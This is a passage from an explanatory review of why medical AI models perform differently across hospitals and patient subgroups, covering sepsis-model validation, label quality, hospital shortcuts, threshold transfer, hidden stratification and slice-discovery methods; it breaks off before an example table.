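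Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested this version at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 hospital encounters. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, give the result for each one:

| Hospital | B | A | E | D | F | H | G | I | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 12.1% | 12.0% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 7.2% | 6.5% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
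| AUROC | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The model performed below the range Epic reported at all nine hospitals. Hospitals A and B supplied 41% of the encounters, and the model was barely better than chance at both. The smallest hospital had almost 34,000 encounters, so sampling noise cannot explain differences this large.

Patel and colleagues combined the nine hospitals with two other studies and got an average AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.70. That interval is for the average across hospitals. Based on the spread among the 11 results, a hospital about to install the model could expect an AUROC anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

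The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the University of Michigan's summary of the study. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to recognise in patients who are already very sick. Across the nine hospitals, the correlation between sepsis rate and AUROC is −0.80. It weakens to −0.21 without hospitals A and B, so the evidence for a general relationship comes mostly from those two hospitals.

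AUROC compares patients with the disease to patients without it, however many there are of each, so a higher disease rate does not lower it by itself. The kinds of patients matter more. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 198,494 encounters at the hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The model's AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital. The overall figure includes many easy comparisons between someone seriously ill and someone who soon went home. A hospital that treats more minor complaints can therefore get a higher AUROC from the same model.

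This probably explains part of the variation between sites in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested the second version of the model at four American health systems. AUROC was 0.82 at the University of Michigan and 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, both large specialist centres, where the median stay was about a day. It was 0.90 at Emory Healthcare and 0.92 at MetroHealth, where the median stay was about five hours. Most sepsis cases at Emory and MetroHealth also began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues think the model recognises those cases more easily.

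Hospital routine also contributed to the differences between sites. The model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. Those patients had no usable warning, but the AUROC does not count them as misses.

### What counts as the disease

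A model's measured performance also depends on how the illness is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for the same patients against three standard definitions of sepsis, under which the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. AUROC was 0.89 with the definition common in research, 0.94 with the one used to report the quality of hospital care, and 0.85 with the one used for public-health surveillance. Changing the definition thus moved AUROC by up to nine points, almost as much as the ten-point range across the four health systems.

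Wong and colleagues' labels may not be fully comparable across hospitals, even though they used one definition everywhere, because that definition counts an infection only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. If one hospital orders cultures more readily than another, the same patient could count as a sepsis case at the first but not the second. The first version of Epic's model had a similar problem because its training data came from cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* points out that billing practices differ between hospitals.

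Labels in chest X-ray datasets usually come from software that searches radiologists' reports for disease names. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) includes a report that the software labelled as pneumonia even though it found nothing to suggest pneumonia. Two radiologists checked a sample of labels from two of the datasets and often disagreed with the labels. A model that has learned one program's mistakes will lose accuracy on data with different mistakes, even if it reads the images equally well.

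Poor labels can make a model look less accurate at a hospital than it is. *From pre-training to downstream performance* (Krones, 2026) tested 14 versions of a chest X-ray model on two sets of images from Stanford. All 14 scored 8 to 11 AUROC points higher on 234 images that experts had labelled by hand than on a larger set of 38,240. The small set gives a noisy estimate and may contain different kinds of patients, but poor labels in the larger set, which presumably came from software, probably explain much of the gap.

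### Features that identify the hospital

A model can also learn to recognise the hospital and use that to guess the diagnosis. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% showed pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% did. AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, Indiana University.

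A network could tell NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays apart more than 99.9% of the time. Scoring each X-ray by its hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking for pneumonia, produced an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined data. Among training sets that differed only in the gap between the two hospitals' pneumonia rates, a tenfold difference led to a higher AUROC on the combined data than equal rates did, but not on X-rays from Indiana.

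An example with round numbers shows how pooling inflates AUROC. Suppose two hospitals supply 10,000 X-rays each, with pneumonia in 34% at the first and 1% at the second. Pair every X-ray that shows pneumonia with every one that does not:

| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Correct if the model knows only the hospital | Correct if AUROC is 0.75 within each hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill at the first hospital, healthy at the second | 58% | 100% | 100% |
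| Both at the same hospital | 41% | 50% | 75% |
| Ill at the second hospital, healthy at the first | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Pooled AUROC | | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Both models give every X-ray from the first hospital a higher score than any from the second. The first model is useless to a doctor at either hospital, yet its pooled AUROC is 0.79. The second is mediocre at both, but its pooled AUROC of 0.89 looks good. Recognising the hospital raises the pooled AUROC only because disease is more common at the first hospital.

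The effect may be visible in models that predict whether an antibiotic will work against a patient's infection. Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) trained such models in *ARMD-Predict* on data from four American medical centres. For meropenem in blood infections, the pooled AUROC was 0.835, while AUROCs for the hospitals they scored separately ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. They left out any hospital with fewer than 25 resistant or 25 susceptible results, but those hospitals would have contributed few of the within-hospital comparisons, so comparisons between hospitals probably raised the pooled figure.

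Modern networks can still easily recognise where an X-ray came from. Rafferty and Rajan trained one that identified which of four public datasets a chest X-ray came from with almost perfect accuracy. When disease rates differ between sources, a diagnostic model could use the source as a shortcut to predict disease, though this result doesn't prove that any model does.

Pathology foundation models, which learn from large collections of unlabelled tissue images, carry the same risk. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, 2025) tested ten of them and found only one whose internal representations reflected tissue type more strongly than medical centre, and only slightly. When a classifier built on these representations got the cancer type wrong, it was often because the image resembled others from the same centre. *Towards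 Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 20 models and found weaknesses in all of them. These tests show that the models encode the medical centre, but how much accuracy falls at a given hospital also depends on the task and on the data used to train the final classifier.

### Thresholds that do not transfer

To raise an alarm, a hospital has to choose a threshold, the score above which it treats a patient as a possible case. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients above the threshold, and *specificity* is the share of healthy patients below it. Both can change greatly while AUROC stays the same, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

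Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around 0 for healthy patients and around 2 for ill patients. AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold of 1 gives 84% sensitivity and 84% specificity. At another hospital, a different scanner adds 1 to every score. Patients still rank in the same order, so AUROC is still 0.92, but the old threshold now gives 98% sensitivity and 50% specificity.

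Rafferty and Rajan found this pattern when they moved seven types of network between the four X-ray datasets. They set each threshold on the dataset used for training and kept it for the others, where sensitivity was usually very high and specificity very low. Networks trained on the Stanford data, for example, had specificities of 56% to 79% there, but at most about a third on X-rays from a Boston hospital. AUROC also fell, from between 0.74 and 0.85 to between 0.56 and 0.70, so shifted scores were not the only problem.

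The second version of the Epic sepsis model is a clearer case, because its AUROC was at least 0.82 at all four health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Sepsis rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

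If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Each health system had already retrained the model on its own past patients, so local training did not make the scores comparable. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital validate the model locally before using it.

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients developed sepsis than at Oregon or Emory. Its sepsis rate was low, so many more patients without sepsis could set off false alarms. If MetroHealth had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own specificity, about half of its flagged patients would develop sepsis.

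Disease rates also affect *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 30% risk, about 30% of them have the disease. At a hospital where the disease is rarer, the same model will overestimate the risk, even if it ranks patients well.

Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the model's odds of resistance for each patient by the ratio of the local odds of resistance to the odds in the training data. Suppose 20% of infections in the training data are resistant and the model gives a patient a 50% chance of resistance. At a hospital where only 5% are resistant, the patient's odds fall from 1 to 0.21, so the corrected chance is 17%. The correction assumes that patients with resistant infections have the same characteristics at both hospitals, and that patients with susceptible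 infections do too.

They tested it by training on three medical centres and predicting at the fourth. Calibration error fell in 15 of 20 comparisons, and the average fell from 0.044 to 0.033. Where resistance rates differed by at least three points, the average fell from 0.061 to 0.037. A real hospital may do less well, because the test used the true resistance rate among the patients being scored, which the hospital would not know in advance.

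Such a correction cannot improve AUROC, because it leaves the order of the patients unchanged. It would not have helped with the worst result that Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues show for models trained only at Stanford. For vancomycin in urine infections, AUROC was 0.838 at Stanford and 0.738 at East Carolina University Health. When they trained models on data from all four centres, AUROC for vancomycin was at least 0.79 at each. The two tests used different patients, but the higher AUROC at East Carolina suggests that adding data from the new hospital can restore some of the lost ranking ability.

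### Different patients or a worse model?

A model can perform worse at an outside hospital because more of the patients there are difficult to predict, even if the model hasn't learned the wrong thing. Suppose its average error is 0.02 for low-risk patients and 0.08 for high-risk patients at every hospital. If 20% of patients are high-risk where the developers tested it, its overall average error is 0.032. At a hospital where 60% are high-risk, it is 0.056.

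*Matched external validation* separates these explanations by giving more weight to outside patients who resemble the original ones. In the example, weighting the second hospital's patients so that 20% are high-risk brings the error back to 0.032. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues applied the method to 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who received a new heart valve through a catheter. They trained a model on data from four hospitals to predict death within 30 days, tested it at the fifth, and repeated this with each hospital as the test site. They measured error by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival).

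Before matching, the model's internal and external results differed at four of the five hospitals. After matching, the gap shrank or disappeared at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4 but remained at Hospital 5. A test without matching would therefore have cast doubt on the model at three hospitals where much of the gap came from a different mix of patients.

Hospital 5 had about 45 deaths among 1,672 patients (2.7%), so chance could account for some of the gap. Its surgeons also reached the heart through the leg less often than those at the other hospitals, in 56% of cases compared with 80% to 95%. Matching adjusts for recorded differences such as this one, but not for differences in care that nobody recorded.

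Azizmalayeri and colleagues also measured how closely each outside patient resembled the training patients. At all five hospitals, the error was much larger for dissimilar patients. At Hospital 4, it rose gradually as patients became less similar and then sharply among the least similar tenth.

The matched result is reassuring for the hospitals that supplied the training data, because their patients are mostly of the familiar kind. Hospital 4 also has to treat unfamiliar patients, and the model's predictions are worse for them, whatever the cause. Matching helps the hospital choose a remedy, such as withholding predictions for unfamiliar patients or retraining the model on more of them.

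### Levels and trends

The sepsis, antibiotic and heart-valve studies each test one model, or one type of model, at several hospitals, so they show that performance differs between hospitals but not how it changes across successive models. Wong and colleagues did compare two versions of the sepsis model, and the newer one was better at all four health systems, which is encouraging, but two versions are too few to establish a trend at any of them.

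Krones's 14 X-ray models allow a better test. He trained them all on NIH data and measured their average AUROC for five diseases there and at three other sites:

| | NIH | Hanoi | Spanish hospital | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest model at NIH | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Best model at NIH | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Correlation with AUROC at NIH, 14 models | – | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

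Models that did better at NIH generally did better at the other sites too. This pattern does not depend on the weakest model, since all three correlations are above 0.9 without it. Stanford's AUROC level was clearly different, though its labels may be partly responsible. AUROC rose at every site, fastest in Hanoi and slowest at Stanford.

Rafferty and Rajan's results look very different. Of their seven networks trained on the Boston data, the one with the highest AUROC on that data (0.893) scored 0.475 on the NIH data, slightly worse than guessing. The one with the lowest AUROC on the Boston data (0.760) scored highest on the NIH data, at 0.741. Across the seven networks, the correlation between the Boston and NIH scores is −0.84, which would be the most worrying kind of trend difference.

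The evidence for it is weak, however. Only two of the networks, both from the same family, did clearly better than guessing on the NIH data. The other five scored close to 0.5, so the differences among them mean little. The researchers also trained each network only once. On the Spanish data, the same seven networks had a correlation of about zero. Two of them had AUROCs of 0.872 and 0.875 at home but scored 0.860 and 0.485 on the Spanish data. This is much like the models in Camelyon17 that were equally accurate until they were tested at a new hospital.

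The two X-ray studies also report different performance at Stanford for networks trained on NIH data, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.54 in Rafferty and Rajan's tests and 0.63 to 0.75 in Krones's. The studies covered different sets of diseases and prepared the images differently, so part of the near-total failure that Rafferty and Rajan report may come from their training procedure rather than from differences between the hospitals.

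## Unlabelled subgroups within a diagnosis

A model can perform equally well at every hospital and still fail the same kind of patient at all of them. This can happen when one diagnosis covers cases that look different. For example, a dataset may give the single label "lung cancer" to solid and partly solid tumours, whether they are near the centre of the lung or at its edge. A labelled class has *hidden stratification* when it contains unlabelled subgroups on which a model performs differently. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) reports it in several medical datasets.

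Training can make the problem worse because it mostly rewards a model for learning the common and obvious forms of a disease, not the rare or faint ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues expect a model to do badly on a subgroup if it has few training examples, subtle visible signs or many wrong labels, or if it lacks a misleading cue that accompanies the diagnosis in other patients.

They tested the effects of rarity and wrong labels on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs with 20 broad classes, each containing five narrower ones. They trained a network on the broad classes only. Its accuracy on some narrower classes was more than 30 points lower than on the broad class as a whole. When they shuffled the narrower labels within each broad class, the variance in accuracy between the five groups fell by 66% on average. Shuffled groups differ only by chance, so chance accounts for roughly a third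 of the original variance and real differences account for the rest.

They then damaged the training data for one narrower class at a time:

| | Dolphins | All marine mammals | Mountains | All outdoor scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 78% | 69% | 90% | 87% |
| Three quarters of the narrower class removed | 64% | 65% | 71% | 82% |
| A quarter of its labels made wrong | 73% | 67% | 73% | 82% |

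Accuracy on mountains fell by 17 to 19 points, but accuracy on outdoor scenes overall fell by only five, because mountains make up just a fifth of the outdoor test images.

### Labelling subgroups in advance

The most direct way to find a failing subgroup is for experts to list the subgroups that might matter, label the test images by subgroup and score the model on each subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *schema completion*. It takes a lot of expert time and misses any subgroup the experts leave off the list.

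A model that detects hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. It found only 90.0% of the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, a type of break in the neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures were 13% of the total but more than half of those the model missed. AUROC did not differ significantly between the subgroups, so comparing AUROCs would not have revealed the problem.

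A model can fail on a common subgroup. In MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", degenerative joint disease was the most common of three subgroups identified by a radiologist, and metal implants were the rarest. A model had an AUROC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 for implants and 0.76 for degenerative disease. Metal is easy to see on an X-ray, whereas the signs of degenerative disease are subtle. The original labels also marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this failure would harm patients, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent.

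Mammography has a similar problem. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that models were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, where the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. This remained true after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age.

### Auditing the model's errors

In an *error audit*, an expert looks through a model's mistakes for a pattern. This takes less work than labelling every subgroup, but the expert has to notice the pattern, which is difficult if the subgroup is rare.

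A radiologist audited a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the chest. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Many of the cases the model missed had no drain, so the radiologist labelled the test cases by whether a drain was visible:

| | All cases | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
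| Sensitivity at 50% specificity | 94% | 99% | 85% |
| Share of positive results that were correct | – | 90% | 60% |

The model had apparently learned to detect pneumothorax by looking for the drain used to treat it. It therefore did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because the condition can be fatal without treatment.

In a shorter version of the study, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) describe differences of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups. The later abstract gives a relative difference of over 20%. For the drains, the 17-point gap in AUROC is 18% of the higher figure and 22% of the lower one.

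The study reports that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, which may be too high. If the study calculated each subgroup's AUROC against the same healthy patients, the overall AUROC of 0.87 would imply a share of about 59%. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) used crowd-sourced labels for 3,543 pneumothorax X-rays from the same NIH collection and found drains in 50% of the men's X-rays and 43% of the women's. The share affects how well the overall AUROC hides the gap between the subgroups, but not the size of that gap.

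Models can probably detect untreated pneumothoraces. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems whose developers excluded images with drains and marked the location of each pneumothorax. Both had AUROCs above 0.94, although on different patients.

### Why a high AUROC can hide untreated cases

AUROC compares each ill patient with each healthy one, so if 90% of ill patients have a drain, 90% of the comparisons involve a treated case. The overall AUROC is then 0.9 times the AUROC for treated cases plus 0.1 times the AUROC for untreated ones.

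The table compares two invented models on 900 treated and 100 untreated cases. The last three rows assume that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group and that each hospital sets its threshold at 90% specificity.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, treated cases | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| AUROC, untreated cases | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, all cases | 0.943 | 0.946 |
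| Treated cases found | 92% | 98% |
| Untreated cases found | 29% | 13% |
| All cases found | 85% | 89% |

The later model looks slightly better on both overall measures, but it misses 87 of the 100 untreated patients instead of 71.

A breakdown by hospital would not help if every hospital had the same mixture of cases, because the earlier model would have an AUROC of 0.943 at each of them. If 5% of cases were untreated at one hospital and 15% at another, the AUROCs would be 0.957 and 0.930. They would differ by less than three points, even though the gap between treated and untreated cases would be 27 points at both hospitals. Finding that gap requires dividing the patients by treatment, or by something closely related to it.

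### How slice discovery works

To find subgroups automatically, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried clustering the images using *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent them. Images with similar embeddings usually share features. Within each diagnosis, they looked for one cluster with a high error rate and another with a low one. For pneumothorax, 17% of the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% of the low-error cluster, so clustering would have led an auditor to the drains. The method largely failed on the bone X-rays. The model did worst on degenerative disease, but that disease was only slightly more common in the high-error cluster (12%) than in the low-error one (8%).

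Later methods, known as *slice discovery* because machine-learning researchers call such subgroups "slices", often include the model's errors in the clustering. An influential early example is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built from three steps:

1. A network trained on pairs of images and text computes an embedding for each image.
2. A clustering algorithm groups images that have similar embeddings and similar combinations of correct label and model prediction.
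3. The method compares each cluster's average embedding with the embeddings of many phrases, after subtracting the average for the cluster's main class, and picks the closest phrase as a description.

For an image with embedding z, correct label y and prediction ŷ, the algorithm measures the fit to cluster j by

P(j) · P(z | j) · [P(y | j) · P(ŷ | j)]^γ.

If γ is zero, the clusters depend only on the embedding, and a cluster may have no unusual errors. If γ is very large, the clusters depend mostly on the type of error, and a single cluster might contain all the missed cases, whatever they look like. The user has to choose a value that produces clusters with both a high error rate and a common feature.

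Eyuboglu and colleagues tested whether Domino could find a known failing subgroup in 1,235 settings, using everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They created these failures by making the subgroup rare, mislabelling it or linking the diagnosis to a misleading cue. Domino found only 36% of the subgroups, though that was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods found. The researchers warn that such tools could give users a false sense of security.

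Slice discovery has nevertheless found plausible new problems. Olesen and colleagues used their own method on a model that detects atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and noticed heart monitor cables in X-rays from the best and worst clusters. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the X-rays they checked from the worst cluster and 10% from the best. Among patients with atelectasis, the figures were 50% and 99%. A model that treats cables as a sign of atelectasis would make these errors. The researchers had to label only a few hundred X-rays to find this pattern, because the clusters had narrowed the search.

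In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues compared discovered subgroups with recorded ones for a model that detects an enlarged heart. All the X-rays came from Stanford, so a breakdown by hospital would have shown nothing. A simplified version of Domino divided them into 15 clusters:

| | Discovered clusters | Groups by recorded properties |
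|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% to 92% | 80% to 94% |
| Sensitivity | 10% to 98% | 39% to 60% |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | 11 of 15 | 8 of 17 |

The recorded properties included age, sex, other diseases and the angle of the X-ray. Bissoto and colleagues found the clusters on one set of X-rays and scored them on another, so chance errors alone do not explain these differences.

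Part of the contrast comes from the method, however, because the clustering used the model's predictions. Grouping patients this way will produce large differences in sensitivity even if the patients have nothing else in common. In the cluster with 61% accuracy, the model called almost every patient ill, which gave 98% sensitivity and 2% specificity. Bissoto and colleagues could not explain this cluster by any recorded property. A cluster with 76% accuracy, in which many patients had pacemakers, is a more convincing example of a subgroup with a shared feature.

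### CAPRA and spectral clustering

Hospitals often lack records of the properties they want to compare. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that takes a list of properties, such as age group, camera type and image quality, and estimates each one from the image. CAPRA calibrates these estimates on a small set of images with recorded properties. Auditors can then compare the estimated groups, and developers can give more weight in training to the groups where the model fails.

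Li and colleagues added CAPRA to five training methods designed to protect groups on which a model performs poorly, and tested each on retinal photographs, skin lesion photographs and chest X-rays. Accuracy in the worst group rose by between 1 and 18 percentage points in 14 of the 15 comparisons. It fell in one chest X-ray comparison, from 77.7% to 74.5%. On skin lesions, the highest worst-group accuracy was still only 49.4%, so a large relative improvement can leave a model unfit for use.

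CAPRA's groups were also compared with the recorded property most closely linked to failure. On retinal photographs, that property was age, and the match was 83%, compared with 38% for groups based on the images alone. This comparison favours CAPRA because it learns to predict age from labelled examples. On chest X-rays, CAPRA's match was 71%, slightly lower than that of the image-only groups and well below the 84% of a method that clusters maps of the image areas that influence the model's output.

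CAPRA would have missed the chest drains unless someone had put them on the list. It is useful when a hospital knows which properties matter but hasn't recorded them, and much less useful when nobody has thought of them.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) groups X-rays without needing a list of subgroups. The method uses a Fourier transform to separate each X-ray into patterns ranging from coarse to fine, then records the average strength at each level of detail. The resulting profile reflects properties such as sharpness and sensor noise, which can vary between machines or between images from the same machine. The method then clusters X-rays whose profiles rise and fall in the same way.

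Halimi and colleagues trained models on Stanford X-rays and tested them on three other collections. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH X-rays, AUROC was 0.835 overall and 0.645 in the worst spectral cluster. Groups defined by age, sex or viewing angle had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.86. To check for noise, they assigned images to clusters at random, keeping the cluster sizes and the mix of ill and healthy patients the same. AUROC varied more between the spectral clusters than between the random ones, in some cases almost twice as much, so the method finds real differences.

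The figure of 0.645 is weaker evidence of a coherent subgroup because it equals the AUROC for the study's "outliers", which combine all the clusters with fewer than ten images. Those images are unusual, but not necessarily in the same way. In two of the nine combinations of disease and collection, the outliers had a higher AUROC than the full test set. Neither the appearance of the images nor the patients' demographics readily explained the differences, so a hospital would know that some X-rays are risky but not what to fix.

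### How far to trust a discovered cluster

The embedding limits what any clustering method can find. Domino was nearly 15 points less precise on everyday photographs when Eyuboglu and colleagues used embeddings from the failing classifier than when they used embeddings from a separate general-purpose network. A classifier may fail on a subgroup because it has not learned the features that set the subgroup apart. The gap was much smaller when a misleading cue caused the failures, since a classifier that relies on a cue has to represent it.

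Changing the embedding also changes which subgroups appear. Bissoto and colleagues repeated their analysis with a network trained on biomedical images and text. The gaps in performance were similar, but four of the 15 new clusters were linked to lung disease, compared with none before. Neither set of clusters is the only correct way to divide the patients, and an auditor who uses only one embedding could miss a problem that another would reveal. Some differences that matter for treatment may not be visible in the image.

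Failing subgroups are especially hard to find when the training labels are wrong. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) deliberately trained chest X-ray models to fail on a known subgroup. They then clustered the images and compared the subgroup's share of a cluster's top ten images with its share of all the model's errors. When the subgroup was rare in training, it made up 30% of all errors and 62% of the top ten images. When the model relied on a misleading cue, the shares were 47% and 57%. When the training labels were wrong, both shares were 67%, so clustering was no better than picking errors at random. Adding the radiologists' reports and technical records to the images lowered the top-ten share to 51%.

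Slice discovery can also return clusters that match none of the failures planted in a simulation. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes a test with two artificial marks added to medical images. Dividing the images by one known mark missed a much larger performance gap caused by the other. Slice discovery found that gap without information about either mark, but it also returned a cluster that did not match the planted subgroups in performance or content. That cluster might reflect another real difference between the images or just noise.

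People can easily misread even a coherent cluster. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students clusters of everyday photographs and asked them to describe where the model failed. The researchers then found other photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below average. The students' descriptions were correct 73% of the time for Domino's clusters, 49% for another method's clusters and 35% for random samples of errors.

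Descriptions that fitted their clusters well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown matched the description, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all discovered clusters. This is probably because these methods select errors, so a cluster might contain mostly misclassified photographs of broccoli on pizza even if the model recognises most other photographs of it. All three students who saw a cluster agreed on its description only a quarter of the time.

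Interpreting medical clusters also requires clinical knowledge. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the word "portable" kept appearing in the reports of misclassified patients. The planted failure affected frontal X-rays, and portable machines usually take X-rays from the front. A clinician could make that connection and then check whether the model fails on all frontal X-rays or only on those from portable machines.

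The remedy depends on what the patients in a cluster have in common. Bissoto and colleagues suggest recalibrating the model if the shared feature is medically relevant, such as body weight, taking another image if the viewing angle distorts the heart, and retraining if the feature is a misleading cue. They tried retraining for the pacemaker cluster, and balanced accuracy on 200 X-rays with known pacemaker labels rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, which could be due to chance. If a clinician finds no common feature, a hospital can still send patients in a high-error cluster to a specialist, provided that the cluster's error rate stays high on new patients.

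## Searching test data for subsets where better models do worse

Slice discovery usually starts from the errors of one model. Researchers who have many models' answers to the same test can instead look for examples that the better models get wrong more often than the weaker ones. They need only a record of which models got which examples right, not a list of subgroups or an embedding.

### The accuracy profile of a single example

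Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, examined test images one at a time. An image's *accuracy profile* plots the probability that a model classifies the image correctly against the model's overall accuracy. To estimate these probabilities for CIFAR-10, they trained each network 50 times and tested it repeatedly during training. The more accurate models in these profiles are therefore mostly the same networks later in training.

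Kaplun and colleagues sort images into four types. Even weak models get "easy" images right, and even strong models get "hard" ones wrong. On "compatible" images, the probability of a correct answer stays close to overall accuracy. On "non-monotone" images, the probability falls over part of the range as overall accuracy rises. They measure this by adding up all the drops. If the probability rises from 20% to 70% and then falls to 40%, the score is 0.3. They count any image that scores above 0.1 as non-monotone.

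Some drops come from ambiguous labels. One photograph labelled "Dalmatian" also shows a soccer ball, which only the more accurate models detect, leading them to give a different answer from the label. To find drops with a different cause, Kaplun and colleagues took CINIC-10, a collection with the same classes as CIFAR-10, and kept only images that a large pretrained model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly. They then chose the 100 most non-monotone images from each of the ten classes. As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. A second type of network, not used to choose the images, showed the same decline.

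When they pretrained both types on ImageNet, accuracy on the 1,000 images rose with accuracy on CIFAR-10. The decline therefore depends on how the models were trained as well as on the images.

### Chance and wrong labels

A single answer from each model is weak evidence of which model does better on a given example. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that two copies of the same language model, fine-tuned with different random seeds, disagreed on about 8% of test examples, although their accuracies differed by only 0.1 points. They therefore trained 50 copies of a small model and 50 of a large one, and compared how often each size got each example right.

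To find out how many declines chance would produce, they also compared two groups, each with half of the small models and half of the large ones. After allowing for chance, the large model was worse on at least 4% of examples in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, even though its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. On about 1% of examples, the small model was almost always right and the large one almost always wrong, which chance would practically never produce.

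Zhong and colleagues then checked the labels of these extreme cases and of other examples by hand, without knowing which were which. They judged 66% of the labels correct for the extreme cases, compared with 86% for the others. Wrong and debatable labels therefore explain some, but not most, of the declines. The researchers could not see what the correctly labelled extreme cases had in common.

Other researchers use the same pattern to find faulty test questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from a standard model of exams in which

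P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty),

where σ is the logistic function. Under this model, a more able test-taker has a better chance on every question. A question that high-scoring models tend to get wrong may then have a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or faulty grading. Across nine benchmarks, experts found clear flaws in up to 84% of the questions that the method flagged. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also uses the answers of many models to detect wrong labels.

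The exam model assumes that a test measures a single ability. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a valid question can correlate negatively with the total score if the test measures several abilities. Reliance on a shortcut also produces negative correlations, because it helps on some examples and hurts on others. Lower accuracy among better models therefore does not, by itself, show whether the cause is a shortcut or a wrong label.

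### How OODSelect works

OODSelect, the method Salaudeen and colleagues used to find the reversed trends described earlier, searches for a whole set of such examples. It starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each OOD example, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here is an invented table with four models and six images:

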